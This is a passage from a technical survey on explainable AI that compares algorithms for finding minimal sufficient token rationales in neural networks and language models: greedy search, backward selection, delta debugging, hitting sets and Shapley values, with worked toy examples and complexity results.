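The theorems are about the worst case. They make it very unlikely that any efficient algorithm works for every network and input, but the proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. A network trained on ordinary text may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for properties that determine how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Bassan and colleagues also note that their results don't directly determine how long heuristic methods take, but they add that Anchors and Carter and colleagues' method have trouble with large inputs.

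The theorems also describe how difficulty grows as networks and inputs get larger, so strictly speaking they imply nothing about one fixed model such as GPT-2, which accepts at most 1,024 tokens. The number of subsets to search is finite for such a model, but a prompt of the maximum length has $2^{1024}$ of them, which is far too many to test.

If a rationale never needs more than six tokens, the number of subsets to test grows roughly with the sixth power of the context length. This growth is polynomial, but a context of 1,000 tokens still has about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ subsets to test. A better algorithm would confine any faster-than-polynomial growth in running time to the size $k$ of the rationale. Barceló and colleagues describe such an algorithm for vertex cover, the problem of choosing $k$ points in a graph so that every link has a chosen end. Its running time is proportional to $2^k$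 times the size of the graph. Set cover is a special case of the rationale problem, and theorists believe it has no such algorithm, so the general rationale problem probably has none either.

Vafa and colleagues state that the yes-or-no version of their problem is NP-hard for sequence models, which include transformers. *Unifying Formal Explanations* constructs its hard cases from ReLU networks, but argues that the results carry over to any architecture at least as expressive, including transformers. This argument concerns what transformers can represent, so it doesn't show how often a trained transformer is hard to explain.

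In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review two other kinds of explanation and find that both are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard to approximate. Counterfactual explanations identify changes to an input that would alter the prediction, and semifactual explanations identify changes that would not.

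## Search algorithms: adding tokens, removing tokens and exact methods

The simplest exact method tests subsets from the smallest upwards and stops at the first sufficient one. Vafa and colleagues ran this exhaustive search on a single GPU with a version of GPT-2 trained on incomplete texts, and it averaged more than 60 seconds per prediction. That average covers only predictions with a minimum rationale of six tokens or fewer, because the search couldn't finish the harder ones. Their greedy search averaged 0.30 seconds over all the predictions. They found exhaustive search infeasible for the original GPT-2, which lacked this training.

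### Adding one token at a time

Vafa and colleagues' greedy rationalization starts with the last context token, which a transformer always needs. In each round, it tries adding every remaining token to the subset, one at a time, and keeps the one that gives the target the highest probability. It stops when the target becomes the model's most probable next token. In one example, the target is "bark" and the subset so far is "dogs". Adding "and" gives the target a probability of .03, "The" .04, "hungry" .13 and "loud" .41, so the search adds "loud".

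Suppose the context has $t$ tokens and the final rationale has $m$. In round $k$, the search runs the model on at most $t-k+1$ subsets of $k$ tokens each. A transformer's attention step compares every pair of tokens in the input, so one run on $k$ tokens takes about $k^2$ comparisons. The total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} k^2\,(t-k+1) \;\leq\; t \sum_{k=1}^{m} k^2 \;=\; O(m^3 t).$$

An ordinary prediction from the full context of $t$ tokens takes about $t^2$ comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to search for a rationale of $m$ tokens grows no faster than this if $m$ grows no faster than the cube root of $t$. For a context of 1,000 tokens and a rationale of ten, the search makes about 380,000 comparisons, compared with about 1,000,000 for one ordinary prediction.

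This count understates the computation the search needs. A transformer also processes each token separately, which takes most of the computation when inputs are short. In the same example, the search feeds the model about 55,000 tokens in total, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary prediction. The search is still fast partly because a GPU can process many candidates at once.

Greedy rationalization always ends, because the full context is sufficient, but it guarantees nothing about the size of the rationale, which may not even be irreducible. In the earlier 50-token example, a deletion pass afterwards would remove the 48 weak tokens and leave the strong pair.

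The stopping rule can also make a rationale too long. The token that raises the target's probability most may raise a rival's probability even more, while another candidate in the same round would already make the target the most probable prediction. Checking whether any candidate does so would require no extra runs of the model.

### Removing one token at a time

Backward elimination starts from the full context and repeatedly removes the token whose absence lowers the target's probability least. It stops when any further removal would make the subset insufficient, so the result is irreducible. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) uses the same kind of removal, under the name greedy pruning, to rank the tokens in a model's written reasoning. One version is designed to preserve the probability of the answer alone, and another is designed to preserve the reasoning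 as well. The paper calls the procedure myopic and doesn't claim the remaining subsets are optimal.

Removal takes far more computation than addition when rationales are short, because most of the runs are on long inputs. With $k$ tokens left, the search tests $k$ candidates of $k-1$ tokens each, so removing every token from a context of length $t$ takes about $t^4/4$ attention comparisons. For 1,000 tokens, this is 250 billion comparisons, roughly 650,000 times as many as in the forward search for ten tokens.

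The backward selection of Carter and colleagues keeps removing tokens after the first failure until none are left, and records the order. It then starts from the empty set and puts the tokens back in reverse order until the subset is sufficient.

Continuing to remove words is worthwhile because the score can rise again after falling. Suppose a sentiment classifier predicts that a review is positive with probability .90 when given the words "nobody", "denies" and "good". The probability is .30 without "nobody", .20 without "denies", .10 without "good", and .95 with "good" alone. Backward elimination stops at three words because removing any one of them leaves an insufficient set. Backward selection continues, removing "nobody", then "denies", then "good". It then adds the words back in reverse order, starting with "good", which is sufficient alone.

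Carter and colleagues prove that the result is irreducible, meaning that dropping any one token makes it insufficient. The subset is insufficient without the last token put back, $i$, because otherwise the rebuilding would have stopped sooner. During removal, the method dropped $i$ from exactly this subset because doing so left the highest score. Dropping any other token would leave a score no higher, so the subset would again be insufficient. The result is also the smallest sufficient subset reached during removal, but there may be a smaller one that removal never reached. For a model that adds up a fixed contribution from each feature, the method finds a sufficient subset of minimum size.

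For $p$ tokens, the search takes on the order of $p^2$ runs. If the hardware can test all the candidates in a round at once, the search takes only $p$ rounds. Finding further subsets in the rest of the text requires repeating the whole procedure.

Carter and colleagues argue that removal handles interactions between tokens better than addition, because it always scores a token together with the other remaining tokens. The 50-token case supports their argument. Dropping either strong token lowers the model's score far more than dropping a weak one, so removal discards the weak tokens and returns the strong pair.

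Duplicated evidence, by contrast, favours forward search, so neither direction is better for all models. In the three-input toy network described earlier, the third input alone guarantees the output, and so do the first two together. A backward search that begins by removing the third input ends with the other two. A forward search tests the third input alone in its first round and finds the minimum.

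### Three searches that miss both optima

In the four-token example, a subset is sufficient if it gives the target a probability above .5, and the minimum rationales are {1,2} and {2,4}. Forward greedy search, backward elimination and backward selection all return {1,3,4}.

| Step | Forward greedy | Backward elimination | Backward selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none, .10 | {1,2,3,4}, .90 | {1,2,3,4}, .90 |
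| 1 | add 3: {3}, .40 | drop 2: {1,3,4}, .70 | drop 2: {1,3,4}, .70 |
| 2 | add 4: {3,4}, .45 | all removals fail, so stop | drop 1: {3,4}, .45 |
| 3 | add 1: {1,3,4}, .70, so stop | – | drop 4: {3}, .40 |
| 4 | – | – | drop 3: none, .10 |
| 5 | – | – | put back 3 (.40), 4 (.45) and 1 (.70), then stop |

Forward search goes wrong in its first round by adding token 3, which is the strongest by itself but belongs to neither minimum rationale, and it can't drop that token later. The backward methods also go wrong at their first step. They drop token 2, which is in both minimum rationales, because the other three tokens still give the target .70. Continuing past the first failure doesn't help here, because backward selection would put token 2 back last.

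Adding tokens in a fixed order of importance does even worse. If each token is scored by the target's probability given that token alone, the order is 3, 2, 1, 4, and the subset becomes sufficient only when it contains all four tokens. Vafa and colleagues used fixed orders to turn attention weights and gradients into rationales they could compare with those from their own method.

A beam search, which keeps several promising subsets after each round, would fix the error. If forward search kept two subsets per round, it would keep {3} and {2} after the first round, then find {1,2} in the second. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* leaves beam search to future work. On a problem this small, exhaustive search is faster still, because it can test {1,2} sixth, after the empty set and the four single tokens.

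### Removing tokens in blocks

Programmers face a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want the shortest input that still crashes it. Delta debugging is a family of methods for this task, first used on bug reports for the Mozilla browser. Its best-known algorithm, ddmin, tries to discard large blocks of the input before individual elements.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes ddmin as a loop that splits the input in half and tests each block alone. If one block passes the test, which here means preserving the prediction, ddmin keeps only that block and starts again. Otherwise, it tests what remains after removing each block and discards any block whose removal passes. When neither step makes progress, it halves the block size. It ends when the blocks are single elements and no removal passes,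 so the result is irreducible.

In the best case, ddmin works like a binary search. If two adjacent tokens out of 64 are enough and always fall in the same half, five halvings isolate them. In the worst case, ddmin takes $n^2 + 3n$ tests for $n$ elements, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022). For 64 tokens, that is 4,288 tests, about twice the maximum for removing tokens one at a time.

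On the four-token example, ddmin first tests {1,2}, which is sufficient. It then tests each token alone, finds that neither is sufficient, and returns {1,2}, the minimum rationale. This result depends on tokens 1 and 2 being adjacent.

An eight-line program from Zhang and colleagues shows how the order of removals can leave ddmin with a result much larger than necessary. Line 5 sets a variable `c` to 3, line 7 replaces that value with one calculated from lines 1 to 4 and 6, and line 8 crashes on `c`. After 30 tests, ddmin has removed only line 5. It cannot remove any of the remaining seven lines, because without line 5 the crash depends on the whole calculation. Lines 5 and 8 alone appear to be enough to cause the crash, since line 8 needs only some value for `c`.

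Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *SkillReducer* that ddmin takes a monotone test and returns a subset-minimal result. Without monotonicity, ddmin guarantees only irreducibility, and only because it retries elements after each successful removal. Under a monotone test, these retries would be pointless, because an element that can't be removed now could never be removed later. In programs and sentences, however, removing one element can make another removable. Line 4 of the program can't be removed before line 6, which uses a value that line 4 defines, and "nobody" can't be removed while "denies" remains. A faster variant, ProbDD, skips many of the repeated tests and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, loses the guarantee of irreducibility.

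Gao and colleagues use ddmin, with a language model as the test, to shorten the descriptions that coding agents use to choose between "skills" (packaged sets of instructions). For each test query, the model chooses from six skills, and a shortened description passes if the model picks the right skill every time. The algorithm deletes clauses, because sentences often combine several signals and single words rarely mean enough alone. Each test takes about two seconds. Together with some paraphrasing, the procedure shortened descriptions by 48% on average.

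They then try the short description in the real agent. If it fails, they restore up to three deleted clauses, each time choosing the one that helps most, and return to the original description if that isn't enough. They estimate that ddmin needs on the order of $n \log n$ tests, which is optimistic because its worst case is quadratic. They also found that agents performed slightly better with shortened skills, which suggests that extra text can do harm. This would be impossible if the test were monotone.

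Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used ddmin to shorten the inputs to neural networks that classify code as vulnerable or safe. In more than 85% of samples, they could delete code without changing a "vulnerable" prediction. When they counted a detection only if the remaining code still contained the original bug, the networks' detection rate fell from the high nineties to about 60%. The networks can therefore often predict "vulnerable" without the bug, but they may still use it when it is present, because a different deletion order might have left a snippet that contains it.

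### Swapping tokens

Parallel Local Search, from Hase and colleagues, can undo an early choice. It solves the version of the problem in which the number of tokens is fixed. Each run starts from a random subset of the permitted size. It then swaps kept tokens for omitted ones to form a subset it hasn't tried, and moves to that subset only if the score improves. Ten runs proceed in parallel and share a limit of about 1,000 passes through the model.

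In the four-token example with a budget of two tokens, exchanging one token at a time leads from any starting pair to {1,2}. A run that starts at {3,4} can move to {2,4} and then to {1,2}. In larger problems, a run can get stuck at a subset that no single exchange improves, which is why the search uses ten runs. Finding a minimum rationale would require repeating the search with different budgets, and a failure at one size wouldn't prove that no sufficient subset of that size exists.

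Hase and colleagues allowed every method the same amount of computation. The most informative comparison was with random search, which draws subsets at random and keeps the best. They also tested LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of a text and uses the coefficients as importance scores. The table shows how many percentage points the classifier's confidence falls when it is given only the selected tokens, averaged over subsets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. Lower is better, and a negative number means confidence rose. All the classifiers were trained on incomplete texts.

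| Dataset | Parallel Local Search | Random search | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 14.2 | 15.4 | 27.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −20.3 | −12.7 | −14.9 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −3.7 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −9.8 | −6.0 | −5.9 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME, a standard tool, beat random search on only one of these five datasets, even though random search uses no information about the model. A new search method should therefore have to beat random search with the same number of runs, but many published comparisons omit this test.

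Hase and colleagues could check every subset of tokens in short texts, typically those with up to about ten tokens. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, so an exhaustive search takes about as many runs as their usual budget.

### Exact search from counterexamples

Robust sufficiency, which requires the prediction to stay the same under every permitted replacement of the omitted words, allows an exact search that doesn't test every subset. If a candidate subset fails, there is a counterexample, a permitted input that keeps all the words in the subset but gets a different prediction. Every robust explanation has to keep at least one of the words that the counterexample changes, because otherwise it would permit the same counterexample.

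A hitting set contains at least one word from each counterexample. The algorithm that La Malfa and colleagues adapted starts with no counterexamples, so its first candidate is the empty set. A verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output is constant over a range of inputs, tests each candidate. If the candidate fails, the algorithm adds the new counterexample to its list and takes the smallest hitting set of the list as the next candidate. The first candidate to pass is a minimum rationale, because every robust explanation is a hitting set and so can't be smaller than the smallest one.

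In the three-input toy network, the empty set fails. Suppose the counterexample changes inputs 2 and 3. Keeping either one fixed would block it, so the next candidate might be {2}. This also fails, with a counterexample that changes inputs 1 and 3. The smallest set that hits both {2,3} and {1,3} is {3}, which passes. The search has proved {3} optimal without testing {1} or any set of two or more inputs.

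Each verification can be slow, and so can finding the smallest hitting set. La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic algorithm often failed to finish, so they added a fast random search for counterexamples that change as few words as possible. Counterexamples that change fewer words rule out more candidate explanations. For example, one that changes a single word proves that every explanation must keep that word.

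They also adapted a branch-and-bound method, which looks for the largest set of words that can all vary without affecting the prediction. The remaining words are the smallest explanation. The method adds words to the varying set one by one and abandons a branch when it couldn't lead to a larger set than the best found so far. The table gives the methods' runtimes for four short texts, with a limit of two hours.

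| Text | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with added counterexamples | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 88 s | 9 s | 48 s |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 115 s | 10 s | 0.4 s |
| A tweet about a day of chores | over 2 h | 1,521 s | 0.4 s |
| A tweet asking for a reply | over 2 h | 159 s | 931 s |

The added counterexamples helped every time, but which method was better varied from text to text. Runtimes also depended heavily on the radius within which the omitted words could move. When it grew from .01 to .1, the reported time rose from 8 seconds to 42 minutes for branch and bound, and from about one minute to one hour for hitting sets. The variation in these times was nearly as large as the times themselves.

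The largest networks in these tests had six layers and about 20,000 parameters, and represented each word with five numbers. Their inputs were at most 100 words long. The GPT-2 model that Vafa and colleagues explained has nearly 40,000 times as many parameters. La Malfa and colleagues extracted explanations for 40 texts from each of three sentiment datasets.

Even with a much faster verifier, hitting sets wouldn't solve the original problem for language models, because the method relies on monotonicity. In the four-token example, removing only token 4 leaves {1,2,3}, which is insufficient. The hitting-set rule would then imply that every sufficient subset contains token 4, but {1,2} is sufficient without it.

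Where the rule does hold, a few counterexamples can bound how far a rationale is from the minimum without a complete search. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) first look for single features whose change alters the prediction. Every sufficient rationale must contain all of these. They then look for pairs of other features whose joint change alters the prediction, since every sufficient rationale must contain at least one member of each pair. The number of single features, plus the fewest features needed to include at least one from every pair, is a lower bound on the size of the minimum rationale.

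Meanwhile, a second process removes features one at a time to produce an irreducible explanation. If that explanation has seven features and the lower bound is five, it is at most 1.4 times the minimum size. In the ten-word review that began "the gorgeously elaborate continuation", changing any one word could alter the prediction, so checking each word separately would have proved in ten checks that the full review was the smallest explanation.

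Bassan and Katz tested this on small networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits or clothing, using the 100 images from each dataset on which the network was least confident. After an hour, the average ratio of explanation size to the lower bound was 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for clothing. These ratios don't contradict the hardness results, which rule out an efficient algorithm that guarantees a good ratio for every network. This method calculates a ratio for one input at a time, without guaranteeing beforehand that the ratio will be small or that the verifier will finish.

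They also speed up removal by sorting the features with LIME and using binary search to find the next one that has to stay. Binary search is valid here because, under robust sufficiency, if a whole group of features can vary safely, so can any part of it. Grouping neighbouring pixels sped up the search even more and kept every run within the one-hour limit, though the explanations contained more pixels. The equivalent for text would be grouping words into phrases or sentences.

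### Networks that select their own rationale

All these methods search again for every prediction. Sufficient subset training, the method of Bassan and colleagues in which a network selects a subset and then runs again on it, moves the work into training. Besides the usual prediction $h_1(x)$, a second output $h_2(x)$ gives each token a number between 0 and 1, and the tokens with at least .5 form the subset $S$. In the second run, replacement values $z$ stand in for the other tokens. Training minimises

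$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}} .$$

The prediction loss, $L_{\text{pred}}$, is the usual penalty for departing from the correct label. The faithfulness loss, $L_{\text{faith}}$, is the cross-entropy between the second run's output and the class predicted in the first run, so it is low when the subset preserves the prediction. The cardinality loss, $L_{\text{card}}$, is the sum of the numbers in $h_2(x)$ and favours small subsets. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ balance the three losses, which makes this a penalised problem rather than a constrained one.

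The replacement values depend on the kind of sufficiency wanted. For robust sufficiency, Bassan and colleagues search the permitted range for the replacements that most disrupt the prediction, and train on those. This search finds difficult cases but doesn't prove that no worse ones exist.

For text, they trained BERT on IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. The table compares the version that uses mask tokens as filler with two searches on ordinarily trained networks. "Sufficient" is the share of subsets that preserved the prediction when mask tokens replaced everything else.

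| Method | IMDB: time | Text kept | Sufficient | SNLI: time | Text kept | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | 0.001 s | 29.0% | 98.1% | 0.001 s | 39.0% | 95.9% |
| Backward selection | 14.9 s | 22.6% | 97.9% | 23.1 s | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Anchors | 22.4 s | 1.1% | 39.6% | 94.8 s | 10.0% | 40.2% |

The trained network selects a subset in about a millisecond, whereas a fifth of the Anchors searches on IMDB exceeded a ten-minute limit. But the network's subsets are long, and on IMDB backward selection preserved the prediction almost as often with fewer tokens. Backward selection's poor result on SNLI is surprising, because it returns only subsets that pass its own sufficiency test. The most likely explanation is that the search used a different filler or threshold from the final test. The mask-token test also doesn't suit Anchors, which is designed to preserve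 predictions under random replacements, although Anchors did no better on SNLI when tested with random replacements.

A version of sufficient subset training with random replacements kept 49.7% of the text on IMDB and 53.7% on SNLI, and about 95% of its subsets preserved the prediction. Both sizes are close to half, which may be where training started. In an experiment with images, Bassan and colleagues found that a very weak cardinality penalty left the subsets at 50% of the input, which they attribute to the random starting weights and the threshold of 0.5. If the text subsets also stayed near their starting point, their length is poor evidence of how many words the prediction needs.

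Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets, and training took about twice as much computation. Some of the subsets are not sufficient, and the others are not guaranteed to be irreducible. A deletion pass would shorten them. It would require some extra model runs, but would start from far fewer tokens than the full text.

In a language model, the second output would have to score every earlier token at every position. Training would also face the shared-representation problem that kept Vafa and colleagues from reusing the 2016 generator and encoder.

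## Why several smallest rationales can exist

A prediction can have several minimum rationales because different words can carry the same evidence. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule-based model that scores the taste of a beer from a review. The model links each opinion word to the nearest aspect word, such as "taste" or "smell". If several positive words describe the taste, only the strongest counts. "Good" and "refreshing" are each worth .6, so the review "Tastes good, refreshing" gets a score of .6. The pairs {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"} are each enough for that score. No single word is enough, so both pairs are minimum rationales.

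Repetition also creates ties, and the number of ties multiplies with each repeated fact the prediction depends on. Suppose a prediction depends on a name and a date, a document mentions each four times, and one mention of each is enough. There are then 4 × 4 = 16 minimum rationales. If the prediction also depends on a place that appears four times, there are 64.

Some ties arise only because words are hidden. In the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. If "smell" is hidden, the aspect word nearest to the second "amazing" is "Tastes", so these two words together give the same taste score as the full review. Camburu and colleagues call this pair an artefact, because the second "amazing" plays no part in the taste score when the input is the full review.

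The yes-or-no constraint also creates ties. In the four-token example, {1,2} and {2,4} tie although they give the target different probabilities, .60 and .52. Raising the threshold to .55 would leave {1,2} as the only minimum rationale. Two subsets of a real text will rarely give the target exactly the same probability, so ties would be uncommon without the yes-or-no constraint.

### How many there can be

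In the majority language, the target token is the majority among 17 random bits, so all the ones are interchangeable. Suppose the model is compatible, the text has ten ones, and the criterion requires $k$ bits. Then any $k$ of the ten ones form a minimum rationale, and there are no others, so there are $\binom{10}{k}$ of them. The last column gives the number of minimum rationales for a text in which all 17 bits are ones.

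| Criterion | Bits needed | Minimum rationales, ten ones | Minimum rationales, 17 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is the top token | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Target leads by at least .2 | 2 | 45 | 136 |
| Target has a probability of at least .9 | 5 | 252 | 6,188 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance of at most .1 | 7 | 120 | 19,448 |
| Prediction survives every replacement (robust) | 9 | 10 | 24,310 |

With ten ones, the number of minimum rationales is highest when each contains five bits. It falls back to ten under robust sufficiency, where each rationale contains nine of the ones and can omit any of the ten. With 17 ones, nearly a fifth of all 131,072 subsets are minimum rationales under robust sufficiency.

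Bassan and colleagues prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the number can grow almost as fast as the number of subsets. For $n$ features, some functions have on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ minimum sufficient subsets for a single input. Their proof uses a function that outputs 1 when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of its $n$ bits are ones, and an input of all ones. Fixing any $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ bits guarantees the output. Fixing fewer does not, because the others could all be zero. The number of minimum subsets is therefore

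$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\; 2^n ,$$

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials. For 100 bits, this is about $10^{29}$, or 8% of all subsets. No function can have more, because minimum subsets all have the same size and no size has more subsets than $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$. Ordinary text is much less symmetric than a row of ones, so this is a worst case and not an estimate for typical prompts.

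Bassan and colleagues prove that there is exactly one subset-minimal set if the same positions must be sufficient for every possible input, rather than for one. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are both sufficient for every input, and take two inputs that agree on the positions that $A$ and $B$ share. A third input can match the first on $A$ and the second on $B$. It must have the same output as the first, because they agree on $A$, and as the second, because they agree on $B$. The first two inputs therefore have the same output, so the shared positions are sufficient on their own. Two different subset-minimal sets can't both exist, because their shared positions would form a smaller sufficient set.

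The unique set can be large, because it contains every feature that can change the output for some input when that feature alone changes. In the majority language, it contains all 17 bits, since each of them decides the outcome in some text. For a language model, it would probably include almost every position in the context. The uniqueness argument also requires that any combination of values be a possible input, but a text that takes some words from one passage and the rest from another may be nonsense.

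### What the smallest rationales have in common

The four-token example has two minimum rationales, {1,2} and {2,4}, and a third subset-minimal one, {1,3,4}. No token belongs to all three. Token 4 is the only token whose removal makes the full context insufficient, so it is necessary in that sense, even though {1,2} is sufficient without it. Someone shown only {1,2} might wrongly conclude that token 4 is irrelevant.

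This can't happen under a monotone criterion. If {1,2} were sufficient, {1,2,3} would be too, so removing token 4 from the full context would make no difference. Under robust sufficiency, every sufficient subset must contain every feature that can flip the prediction when it alone changes. Bassan and colleagues prove that these are the only features that all sufficient subsets share.

A report can avoid an arbitrary choice by giving the intersection of the minimum rationales, the tokens that all of them contain. In the four-token example, the intersection is token 2, which on its own gives the target a probability of only .25. In the majority text with ten ones, the intersection is empty even under robust sufficiency. Each minimum rationale contains nine of the ten ones, which is more than half of the text, but each 1 is missing from one of the rationales.

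The union, by contrast, contains all ten ones in the same text, so a reader couldn't tell from it that any nine are enough. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defines a union of this kind over all subset-minimal explanations, not only the smallest. Such a union helps answer whether a single feature, such as an applicant's gender, can play any part in justifying a decision. If the criterion isn't monotone, however, the union of sufficient subsets may itself be insufficient.

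The union is also much harder to compute. For neural networks with inputs of 0 or 1, Bassan and colleagues show that one can efficiently decide whether a feature belongs to every sufficient subset, by flipping it and running the network again. Deciding whether a feature belongs to none of the subset-minimal ones is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems. This second problem is coNP-complete even for free binary decision diagrams.

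### Reporting one rationale or several

Vafa and colleagues accept any one minimum rationale. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a few words are enough, but the choice of words can then depend on details of the search. Two exhaustive searches of the four-token example could return {1,2} and {2,4} because they tested the pairs in different orders. In the majority text under the .9 threshold, two minimum rationales chosen at random share only half of their five bits on average. So two models with different rationales for the same prediction don't necessarily rely on different evidence.

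A better comparison is to test one model's rationale on the other model. Carter and colleagues did this with two kinds of neural network trained to rate the aroma of beers from reviews. The two were about equally accurate, but a subset of words that was sufficient for one was typically insufficient for the other. This is stronger evidence that the models differ than a low overlap between their rationales would be.

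Choosing the minimum rationale with the highest target probability would resolve many ties. In the four-token example, it would select {1,2} over {2,4}. The search then has to test every subset of the minimum size instead of stopping at the first success, which means 15,890,700 subsets for six tokens out of 50. Greedy rationalization is faster but doesn't guarantee finding the subset with the highest target probability. This rule also can't break ties when the evidence is symmetric, as in the majority text, where all 252 minimum rationales give the target a probability of .927.

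Carter and colleagues collect subsets that share no words, and stop searching when the remaining text no longer supports the decision. They require the subsets to be disjoint to keep the computation manageable and the number of subsets small. For aroma, most beer reviews yielded only one or two subsets. They prove that the model never makes the same decision once the whole collection is masked, as long as the collection doesn't cover the entire text. They also prove that the method finds every alternative if the model scores separate groups of words, each sufficient alone, and takes the highest score.

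The method misses rationales that overlap with one it has already found, though. As Camburu and colleagues point out, it wouldn't find {"Tastes", "refreshing"} after {"Tastes", "good"}, because "Tastes" is already in the first subset. In the four-token example, any two subset-minimal rationales overlap, so the collection can contain only one. Backward selection finds {1,3,4} first. Only token 2 is left, and it is insufficient by itself, so the collection includes neither minimum rationale.

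The method can even miss alternatives that don't overlap. Under the top-token criterion, each 1 in the majority text is a minimum rationale. After the method masks three of them, seven ones and seven zeros remain, the two answers tie, and the search stops. It reports only three of the ten minimum rationales, although each of the other seven is still sufficient alone. The search stops when the remaining text as a whole is insufficient, but under a criterion that isn't monotone, an insufficient text can contain a sufficient subset.

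### Shapley values

Another response is to give every token a score that takes all the subsets into account. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. For tokens, imagine adding them to an empty context one at a time. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the model's score when that token arrives, over all possible orders:

$$w_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

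Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ is the score given the tokens in $S$. The values are unique and add up to the score for the full context minus the score for the empty context.

For "Tastes good, refreshing", the Shapley values are .4 for "Tastes" and .1 each for "good" and "refreshing". The equal values show the symmetry between the two opinion words, which a single minimum rationale would hide. But Camburu and colleagues object that the values don't show whether the model needs both words or either one. A different model could give "Tastes" alone .3 and add another .3 only when both opinion words are also present. It would have the same Shapley values, but its only rationale for the score of .6 would be the whole review.

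In the four-token example, the Shapley values are .220 for token 3, .195 for token 2, .193 for token 1 and .192 for token 4. Token 3 ranks first, although it belongs to neither minimum rationale, and the top two tokens, {2,3}, are again insufficient.

Such disagreements don't mean that either method is wrong. Camburu and colleagues consider a model that scores a film review .9 if it contains "very good", otherwise .7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise .6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the minimum rationale is {"very", "good"}, while the Shapley values are .417 for "good", .367 for "nice" and .116 for "very". Removing "nice" from the full review wouldn't change the score, but it would if "good" were also missing, and Shapley values average over such cases. A minimum rationale shows only which words are enough for this score.

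Camburu and colleagues suggest using both minimal sufficient rationales and Shapley values, and one of their examples shows why. A model adds up the scores for three aspects of a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste". The scores for smell and taste cancel out, so {"amazing", "appearance"} gives the full score. This rationale omits the evidence from "good" and "bad", which their nonzero Shapley values reveal. Two pairs that the paper does not list, {"amazing", "smell"} and {"amazing", "taste"}, also preserve the score, because "amazing" attaches to whichever aspect word remains.

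### Subsets whose change flips the prediction

Listing every subset-minimal rationale avoids an arbitrary choice, and under a monotone criterion this can be done indirectly, through contrastive sets. A set of features is contrastive if changing only those features can flip the prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) emphasises the word "can", using the example of a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or if $x_3$ is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 0. Changing $x_2$ to 1 flips the output only if $x_1$ stays at 1, whereas changing $x_3$ to 1 flips it whatever the other values are. Both {2} and {3} are contrastive, and the only subset-minimal rationale is {2,3}.

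This is an instance of a general duality, which *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives from earlier work on inconsistent logical formulas. Each subset-minimal rationale is a minimal hitting set of the minimal contrastive sets: it shares at least one feature with each of them, and would miss one if it lost any feature. The reverse also holds. "Tastes good, refreshing" has two minimal contrastive sets, because hiding "Tastes" destroys the score and so does hiding both "good" and "refreshing". A minimal hitting set must therefore contain "Tastes" and one of the other two words, which gives the two minimum rationales.

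The proof has two halves. The first is that every sufficient subset shares a feature with every contrastive set. This half needs monotonicity and is the rule behind the exact search described earlier. The second is that if a subset is insufficient, the features outside it form a contrastive set, which shares no feature with the subset. Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, note that contrastive sets are also monotone, because allowing more features to change can't remove a change that already flips the prediction.

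Without monotonicity, the duality no longer holds. In the four-token example, the minimal sets whose removal leaves an insufficient context are {4}, {1,2} and {2,3}. Their minimal hitting sets are {2,4} and {1,3,4}, so the method misses {1,2}. Only the first half of the proof fails, so every hitting set is still sufficient. The hitting sets are exactly the super-sufficient subsets, those that stay sufficient no matter which tokens one adds.

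Where the duality holds, finding the contrastive sets and then computing a minimum hitting set is often more efficient than searching for a minimum explanation directly, according to Bassan and colleagues' paper on reactive systems. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that one can list all the minimal contrastive sets of a decision tree in polynomial time; the same isn't true of its minimal sufficient subsets. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some subset-minimal explanation exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive set. For a decision tree with yes-or-no features, one can therefore find the union of all subset-minimal rationales without listing each one.

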